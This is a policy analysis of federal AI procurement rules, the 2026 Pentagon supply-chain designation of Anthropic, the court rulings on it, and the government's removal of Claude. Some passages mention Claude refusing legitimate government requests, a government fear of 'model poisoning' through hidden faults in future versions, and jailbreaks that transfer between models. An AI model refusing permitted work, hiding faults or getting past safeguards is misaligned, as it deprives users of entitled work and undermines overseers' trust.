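OMB issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers using it. Neither applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

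M-25-22 requires contract terms that protect agencies from vendor lock-in, which happens when changing supplier becomes too expensive. The terms can include help from the old supplier with the switch, portable data and models, and rights to code written under the contract. GSA's AI clause adds rules on exporting data. M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025 and to later extensions of older contracts, so it was not in effect for the orders agencies placed that August under the first OneGov offers.

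M-25-22 assumes that the agency, rather than the supplier, will end the relationship. Its advice on closing a contract starts from the agency's decision not to extend it. The reasons it gives for retiring an AI system are changes in cost, agency needs, the vendor's requirements or the model's performance. It does not list a supplier removing the model mid-contract.

Two of its provisions could nevertheless affect a withdrawal. OMB encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one fails to meet performance standards. A developer with that term in its contract has an agreed way to roll back a model, which is one of the milder kinds of safety-driven withdrawal. OMB also wants agencies to ensure that the components needed to run an AI system remain available "for as long as it may be necessary". An agency could cite that phrase to a developer that wanted to remove a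 model, although it comes from a passage on intellectual property and seems to be mainly about licences.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test the system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and, where feasible, include a fail-safe. The assessment must compare the AI with the agency's existing way of working and consider the effects of not using AI. An agency that did this carefully would already know much of what it needs to plan for losing the model.

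M-25-21 could also slow down a replacement. Agencies must plan to reassess a system after a "significant modification", which includes a change that makes earlier tests or training misleading. Replacing one developer's model with another's would often qualify.

For example, the VA uses AI to summarise clinical data, one of its 215 high-impact uses. If the developer withdrew the underlying model and engineers connected an approved substitute two days later, the VA would still have to test the new summaries, update the assessment, have an independent reviewer examine it, and get an official to accept the risk. Until those steps were complete, doctors and nurses would have to read the full records.

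The VA could shorten this in two ways. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves it. The officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and a requirement that delayed replacing a hospital's usual tool might well qualify. Either route would replace a model that had proved unsafe with one that had been less thoroughly tested.

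### When the agency itself must stop

M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact uses up to the minimum practices or "safely discontinue" them. It also requires a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs badly. An agency could use the same plan when a developer withdrew a model, because staff would have to take similar steps, such as disabling the tool, telling its users and going back to the earlier process.

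The deadline seems to have led agencies to change labels more than systems. FedScoop reported that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, some adding detail and some removing the high-impact label, but it did not name any system that an agency had shut down to comply. Agencies had retired about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, but that figure includes tools they dropped for any reason.

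Agencies had also listed 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. Many argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision when it informs the person who decides.

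Some of these decisions may well be right, since a tool that drafts a summary for a caseworker has less influence than one that rejects a claim. But when a use loses the label, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test it, assess it or give it a fail-safe. The agency would be less prepared if the developer withdrew the model.

### What auditors have found

Auditors have paid more attention to whether agencies know what AI they have than to whether they could replace it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting AI uses had supplied some incomplete or inaccurate data. Problems remained in the 2025 inventory, for which FedScoop reported that some agencies lacked the identification numbers needed to track a use from year to year. An agency with a poor inventory would struggle to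 find every tool that relied on a withdrawn model.

GAO's July 2025 review of generative AI found that reported uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 to 282 in a year. It also described problems with budgets, technical resources and keeping policies up to date, any of which could delay switching models.

Each agency's inspector general reviews contingency planning in an annual security evaluation, checking whether the agency has analysed the effect of losing its systems and whether it tests its plans. GAO reported that for fiscal 2020, inspectors general rated security programmes effective at only seven of 23 large civilian agencies. Those ratings are old and cover much more than contingency planning, but an agency that does not test its plans for ordinary failures is unlikely to have rehearsed the loss of a model.

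### Would a second supplier solve the problem?

Buying from several developers is the most obvious protection against losing one. It works well for general chatbots, especially on shared portals. It has also become cheaper, because the 2026 OneGov deals for ChatGPT and Claude let an agency pay very little to keep a second supplier available until it needs one.

A second contract is less useful when the agency has built its work around the first model. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort 5,000 public comments a day by subject. The old model sorted 95% correctly, and the substitute, given the same instructions, sorts 90% correctly. The tool would appear to work normally, but misfiled comments would double from 250 to 500 a day. Staff would discover this only if they tested the substitute on comments whose correct subjects they already knew. They would then have to rewrite the instructions,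 repeat the test, and teach reviewers which mistakes to look for.

The total work may be manageable for a workforce of three million. If defense staff had built 200,000 agents on GenAI.mil and one in ten needed an hour of retesting, the retesting would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten people. But the work would all arrive at once, and some of the people who built the agents would have moved to other posts without leaving instructions.

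Agencies can do much of this work in advance by keeping a set of test questions for each important tool and trying them on a second model every few months. M-25-22 helps by suggesting that agencies favour suppliers with well-defined interfaces and thorough documentation, including testing scripts. But regular testing takes staff time, and officials may reasonably doubt that they will ever need the second model. Agencies would probably test more often if OMB required it or inspectors general asked to see the results.

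A second supplier also offers little protection if both models have the same fault. Researchers have found that ways of getting around one model's safeguards often work on others. If the developer withdrew its model because it was too good at hacking, a substitute that could do the same work for a military cyber unit might be just as dangerous. The unit would then need people who could do the work without either model.

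## Does the Pentagon treat a supplier's power to limit or switch off a model as a risk?

In March 2026, the Pentagon formally found that Anthropic's control over Claude was a risk to national security. It made the finding under two laws, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld it under one of them. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on how the military could use the model, but had not withdrawn anything. The Pentagon also argued, however, that a supplier might disable or alter a model that troops depended on, as a developer would in a safety-driven withdrawal.

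### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

Defense users worked under Anthropic's limits for months without a public dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit, wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

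In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

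The Pentagon had good reasons to object to suppliers limiting how it uses their models. Commanders answer to elected officials under laws that Congress writes and courts enforce, whereas a company answers to its owners. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden missions, an officer might have to check, in the middle of an operation, which model had which exceptions. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department's other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

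Anthropic's reasons differed for the two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. The company that trains and tests a model is well placed to judge its reliability. On surveillance, his main argument was that existing law had not been written to address the kind of surveillance of Americans that AI made possible, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. He also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

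Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This makes it hard to accuse the company of using its position to coerce the military. But the offer was less useful then than it would have been later, because Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud and could not have been replaced immediately.

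### From an ultimatum to a designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

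Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because using the Defense Production Act would mean that Anthropic was essential to national security. The government could answer that a supplier may be both essential and risky, since losing a product does most harm to a customer who relies on it. But the act would have put Claude into more military work, while the designation took it out. An official who feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model would be unlikely to want the military to use it more.

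After Anthropic refused, Hegseth announced the designation on social media on 27 February. He declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the department, however, for up to six months. The formal determinations followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

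Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the two designations were made under different laws. One used 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a narrow statute about defense systems. The other used 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies to purchasing across the government. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Congress passed it out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left the Defense Department's networks open to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Before using the power, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in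 writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to Congress.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael made the Pentagon's written case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. On 17 March, in a sworn declaration for Lin's court, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

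Anthropic replied with sworn evidence from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of its public-sector business. He said the company gives the model to the department or a prime contractor, and afterwards cannot access, alter or shut it down, or see what users ask it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The deployed model changes only if Anthropic trains a new one and the department and the cloud providers test and install it. Anthropic's two limits on the department were therefore only contract terms, which the company had no technical way to enforce.

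The government offered no evidence against this account. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access to the deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would hide a fault in a future version.

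The concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because testers could easily miss a hidden fault that appeared only in rare circumstances. At a hearing on 30 July, the government's lawyers argued that the department could not evaluate something so enormous and opaque the way it would a piece of hardware, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But every developer's models are this hard to evaluate, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that the department decides when to install a new version, and that the government had not claimed to find any wrongdoing when it audited the Anthropic technology it already had.

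The evidence that helped Anthropic in court also shows that it could not have withdrawn Claude from these systems by itself. If its researchers had found a dangerous fault in Claude Gov that February, they could only have asked the department and its contractors to remove the model. A developer that hosts its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Enterprise, can withdraw it within minutes. But Michael's original accusation, which was wrong about Claude Gov, would be correct about such a developer.

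### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. She wrote that Congress had been concerned with covert acts, while Anthropic had openly stated its position on a contract. Many defense suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update. In Lin's view, only Anthropic's questions and public disagreement set it apart from them. She found that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms.

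She also found that the department had skipped legally required steps. Hegseth had asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of any. The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic, for example. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

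Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext. Michael's memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department. On that argument, as Lin noted, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The government could still answer that it saw the danger in Anthropic's contract terms, which a new contract would have fixed, but that would conflict with its lawyers' argument.

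The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The company lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

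A developer that withdrew a model could use only part of this ruling. The First Amendment would protect it from punishment for publicly explaining the danger. But removing the model is a business decision, and the government could say that it was responding to the lost service. The holding on notice might be more useful. Lin found that the department had misunderstood how Claude worked, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. A developer accused of abandoning its military customers would want to show its evidence of the fault before officials decided anything.

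### The appeals court's ruling

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which reviewed the section 4713 designation, had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against judges interfering in the supply of AI during a war. At the May argument, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

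The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that section 4713 applies to "any person" who may sabotage a product, add a malicious function to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.

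Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the central passages. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work the department considered necessary and authorized by the contract. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

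The majority relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. It did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a running system, a claim the government had abandoned, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which is critical of the ruling. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. One refusal the government raised in the dispute involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model in 2025. Some of the agency's requests failed, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

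On the other issues, the majority gave the department considerable freedom. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" with Anthropic instead of reviewing each system that used Claude. It thought the situation was urgent enough to let Anthropic respond only after the designation, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also found no causal connection between Anthropic's speech and the designation, because the department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and acted only when contract talks failed.

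Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same history, noting that the department had tolerated Anthropic's usage limits for two years and acted only once the disagreement became public. The contract talks broke down in the same week that Amodei published his refusal, so the timing does not show which caused the designation. Michael's email of 4 March is stronger evidence, because he is unlikely to have wanted a deal with a company he believed was likely to sabotage its product.

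Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive conduct because it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. Her reading fits the list better, since "maliciously" would add little if a supplier's ordinary control over its product were enough. The majority can reply that a military user who loses a function suffers the same harm whatever the supplier's motive.

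| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to the D.C. Circuit majority; yes, according to the dissent |
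| Result for Anthropic | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which is worded differently from the statute it was applying. But the Pentagon needed only one valid designation to exclude Claude from defense work. Such exclusions take effect through FAR 52.204-30, a contract clause that prohibits contractors from providing or using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers uses such as a contractor's own accounting software that runs on Claude.

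The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the government, but Section 4713 is not limited to defense, so the majority's reading of "manipulate" could matter to civilian agencies too. GSA issued its own supply-chain clause, GSAR 552.540-71, in July 2026.

### Requests for another hearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company argued the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department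 of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought Anthropic's chances were better than usual because one judge had dissented, the California court had disagreed about retaliation, and the issues were new. The government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, which put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

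The department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, according to Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. By then, Anthropic had given several agencies access to its Mythos model, and officials were discussing with the company how to use it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but the D.C. Circuit majority considered the government's continued work with Anthropic too limited to matter.

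### What the other developers accepted

Hegseth's order of 9 January applies to any contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI face the same demand for "any lawful use" when they sign new contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic.

Amodei criticised that agreement in a memo to his staff, which a news site published in March. He wrote that OpenAI and the department had agreed on a "safety layer", which he called "safety theater". He was not a neutral source, because OpenAI had just won business that his own company had lost. But if his description was roughly right, OpenAI had accepted the department's wording on lawful uses and kept some control by technical means, whereas Anthropic had relied on a contractual ban.

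A technical safeguard can matter more to a user than a contractual one, because a filter would stop a prohibited request that an analyst could otherwise type in and get answered. The D.C. Circuit majority objected to restrictions that prevent a model from performing tasks, and a filter does that more directly than a usage policy. If the department accepted a safety layer from OpenAI, it cannot have considered all supplier control unacceptable. It probably cared more about who made the final decision on a mission and whether it trusted the supplier.

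A clause on lawful uses determines what the customer may do with a model while the customer has it. On its own, it does not oblige the developer to keep a particular version running, loosen safeguards on request or remain a supplier until the contract ends. Google could accept "any lawful use" of Gemini and still replace a faulty version unless another term prevented it, and xAI could do the same with Grok.

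The Pentagon could close that gap by requiring a minimum notice period, or the right to keep using the old version until it has tested a new one. The strongest protection would be to hold the model itself, as the Pentagon and its contractors do with Claude Gov. The first draft of GSA's AI clause, which GSA later softened, would have provided some of this protection.

### Would a safety-driven withdrawal count as a supply-chain risk?

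Under Lin's reading of section 3252, a developer that announces a fault and removes the model would almost certainly not count as a risk, because it is acting openly and Lin held that the law is aimed at covert sabotage. A developer that secretly weakened a model for military users would be much more likely to count as one, even if it had a good safety reason.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 is more threatening. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it acted for safety. Amodei had given a safety reason for one of Anthropic's two limits, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but this did not protect the company. National Law Review warns that the ruling could apply to any online service that can cut off a customer for not paying, because such a service could "deny" the government access. A developer that can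 switch off a model for safety reasons can deny access in the same way.

The ruling might apply most easily to a partial withdrawal. Suppose a developer learned that criminals were using its model to break into hospitals, and blocked help with hacking for every customer. The model would then refuse a military cyber unit's requests for lawful work that the contract allowed. The majority described the department's fear about Claude in almost the same terms.

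A developer's own warnings could also count against it. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a group aligned with Trump had cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of advanced AI in urging the court not to rehear the case. A company that withdraws a model has to say, publicly or privately, that the model is dangerous, which may give officials a reason to distrust its other products. In Lin's case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about AI's potential for "catastrophic misuse". A developer that feared a designation might well describe a fault more vaguely, which would make it harder for agencies to protect themselves.

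There are also good reasons to expect different treatment. The Pentagon objected to a company choosing which military missions its product could support, but a developer that removes a model from everyone, including banks and schools, makes no judgement about any mission. The fault that prompts a withdrawal might also be a worse supply-chain problem than the withdrawal itself. If foreign hackers could take control of a model, an adversary could subvert the system, and the Pentagon should want the model withdrawn.

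Designating the developer would not bring the model back either. It would exclude the company's products from defense work, including the older or safer version that the department might need as a replacement. Officials might still designate a developer to deter other suppliers, and Lin found that they had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. But section 4713 permits designation without requiring it. The Pentagon still buys from companies that could cut off its access, and so far Anthropic is the only one of the four developers it has designated.

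How a developer acted would probably matter more than why. Suppose it found that its model inserts security holes into the code it writes, showed the department its tests, offered the previous version and made the switch two days later with the department's agreement. That would be hard to call manipulation, because the department chose the change. If the developer had instead replaced the model overnight during an air campaign without telling anyone, its safety reason would have been the same, but the Pentagon could say that it had changed a military system without permission. The majority's ruling would support that claim unless the full court adopts Henderson's view.

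## How long did it take the government to remove Claude in 2026?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told its staff the same day that it was disabling Claude. The Pentagon took just over seven months, announcing on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This is the only removal of a leading AI model from government on such a scale. It was unusual because the government wanted the model gone, Anthropic offered to help, and nobody had found a new fault in it.

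The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated in October, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon and similar users six months; GSA and HHS act the same day |
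| 28 February | The US and Israel attack Iran, with Claude in use by the US military |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer sets a 180-day deadline, which falls on 2 September |
| 26 March | A California court blocks the president's order and one of the Pentagon's two designations |
| 2 April | The Pentagon issues a second memo and restarts the 180 days, so the deadline becomes 29 September |
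| 3 April | GSA restores Claude to USAi and the Schedule |
| 1 May | By this date, the Pentagon has agreed to use models and services from eight other companies on classified systems |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own removal order |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory tells its contractors to remove Claude by 1 September |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says about 90% of the classified work has moved |
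| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Pentagon's other designation |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

### Civilian agencies switched Claude off, then on again

HHS's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, announced the shutdown by email and promised a fuller message the following week. The State Department said it was taking immediate steps to comply, FedScoop reported. GSA dropped Claude from USAi and the Schedule. Agencies could no longer order Claude through the Schedule, but those that had already ordered it still had to close their own accounts.

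HHS could probably move this fast because most of its staff used Claude as a chat assistant on servers outside the department. An administrator can disable the logins in an afternoon without breaking any other government system.

The courts then reversed the civilian removal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from enforcing the president's directive, or keeping any guidance based on it, until Judge Rita Lin could decide the case. She delayed the order's effect for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court to intervene. On 3 April, GSA withdrew its February announcement and said it would again offer Anthropic's models to other agencies and in its own staff chatbot.

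On 6 April, the government reported to Lin that agencies had rescinded their guidance against Anthropic, restored access to its products and told contractors to reinstate them, according to Mayrell (2026) in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*. HHS staff got back their accounts and old conversations, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion'*. They had been without Claude for about five weeks. HHS had kept their chat histories when it closed the accounts, which made the shutdown easy to undo.

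The injunction allowed agencies to use Claude but did not make them buy it, and the FCC waited until July to order it again.

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation under section 4713. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) concluded that this had undone Lin's injunction. That seems to be a mistake, and the October briefing does not repeat it. The two courts were reviewing different legal actions, so the D.C. Circuit's refusal let the Pentagon keep excluding Claude but did not revive the president's order to civilian agencies.

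Civilian use soon passed its old level. In October, Anthropic said use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year, according to Business Today, which noted that nobody had independently verified the figures.

### The Pentagon's deadline kept moving

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The 180-day limit in the March memo from Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, ran to 2 September. Lin's injunction blocked the designation under section 3252 but left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. Davies issued a new memo on 2 April. Breaking Defense obtained it and found it almost identical to the first, except that it no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The government told the court that the department would keep moving to other providers, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction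 blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

The department had therefore kept the removal but dropped the reason the court had blocked. The new memo also reset the deadline, giving everyone 27 more days.

The March memo told officials to start with the systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. It also allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances" (Alper 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). A unit had to show that it was doing mission-critical work with no viable alternative and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Only Davies could approve an exemption, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, predicted "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon has not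 said publicly how many it received or granted, so outsiders cannot tell how much work continued under exemptions.

### Finding a replacement

The Pentagon's quick deal with OpenAI did not give analysts a working substitute for Claude, which had been the only model on the classified networks. On 17 March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving military operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 8 June, 101 days after the order, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified use.

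Michael later blamed the department for part of this, saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He worried that the model might fall behind its competitors. A second model on the classified network would also have shortened the wait for a replacement, because its security reviews would already have been finished.

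Once a new model was available, engineers had to connect it to everything that had used the old one. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in certain parts of the classified environment, where it worked more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. It had no connection to weapons. The Pentagon still had to replace even this fairly simple use of AI one integration at a time. A model that carried out long tasks by itself, with access to many systems, would probably be harder to replace.

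The people with the most elaborate routines built around Claude had the most to relearn, and they had to do it during a war. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them and finding patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, sometimes with less than four hours before the next strike. His figures cover the whole effort, not Claude's share of it, but at that pace commanders might put off a change because an extra hour spent checking an unfamiliar model's summaries would use up a quarter of a four-hour cycle.

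### Slow paperwork and hidden dependencies

Some of the delay came from passing the order down, not from the technology. The Air Force took 49 days after Davies's April memo to issue its own order, which was less than a page long, and Breaking Defense found no explanation for the wait. The Air Force Research Laboratory took another 49 days to send its notice to contractors. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them, although some had apparently heard about the deadline earlier.

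Finding every use was difficult. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it rents sends text to Claude. Turner told Alper that firms might also struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

Some contractors had moved much faster than the government. Alexander Harstrick, a defense start-up investor, said in early March that companies he backs were already replacing Claude because most had large defense contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly. Capital Brief, which quoted him, also cited a Reuters report that Lockheed Martin and other large contractors would probably remove Claude. The Congressional Research Service reported that other firms waited to see how the dispute ended.

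Companies had good reasons either to remove Claude quickly or to wait. A start-up that depends on the Pentagon cannot risk losing its main customer. But a company that removed Claude in the first week could have received instructions to reinstate it in April and remove it again in July. Anthropic's lawsuits were still running that summer, and a win for the company might have forced agencies and contractors to undo their work again, so officials also had reason to go slowly.

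### When did Claude leave Maven?

Michael told reporters on 10 September that all work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved off Claude "months ago". *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, summarised a BBC report that followed the Pentagon's announcement of 5 October and gave a different account. Several people familiar with the matter had told the BBC that the Pentagon was still using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and intelligence gathering and in support of operations against Iran. They described Claude as part of Maven, where it and other language models helped identify possible targets from satellite images and drone footage.

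Neither account is easy to check. The BBC's sources were anonymous, while Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the department could do without the company. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Maven can run several models, so the Pentagon could have made ChatGPT and Grok the standard choices months earlier while some analysts kept using Claude. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Claude tools, including the Mythos models, throughout the dispute, which fits the earlier report that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos.

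Michael's 90% figure needs the same caution, since he did not say what he was counting. If he meant 90% of systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used.

A department spokesperson then told MeriTalk that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC could not establish why the Pentagon had missed its deadline. Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it can be to remove these tools once they are built into other systems.

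### What it cost

Nobody has published a measured cost for the removal. In its October briefing, the Congressional Research Service still listed the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might want to ask.

The Pentagon probably did not pay much for Claude itself during the changeover. On 26 February, Amodei promised to work for a smooth transition to another supplier and to avoid disrupting military operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. After the formal designation, he offered the models at nominal cost, and continued help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition required and the government allowed. The main expense would have been staff time spent testing replacements, rewriting software, searching for hidden uses and learning new tools.

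The evidence about the effect on users is anecdotal. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. But this official was comparing commercial Claude with GenAI.mil, which never offered Claude, and blamed the portal's missing features, such as a connection to the user's inbox. That gap existed before the removal and would have remained if Claude had stayed.

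Anthropic said its exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has assessed that figure. The company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, so any loss occurred during very rapid growth.

### A removal that the customer ordered

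The Pentagon kept Claude running while it tested alternatives, and Anthropic agreed to keep supplying it. Military users therefore always had a working model. A developer withdrawing a model for safety reasons would want it switched off before a replacement was ready, and the Pentagon's experience gives little idea of how military users would cope with that.

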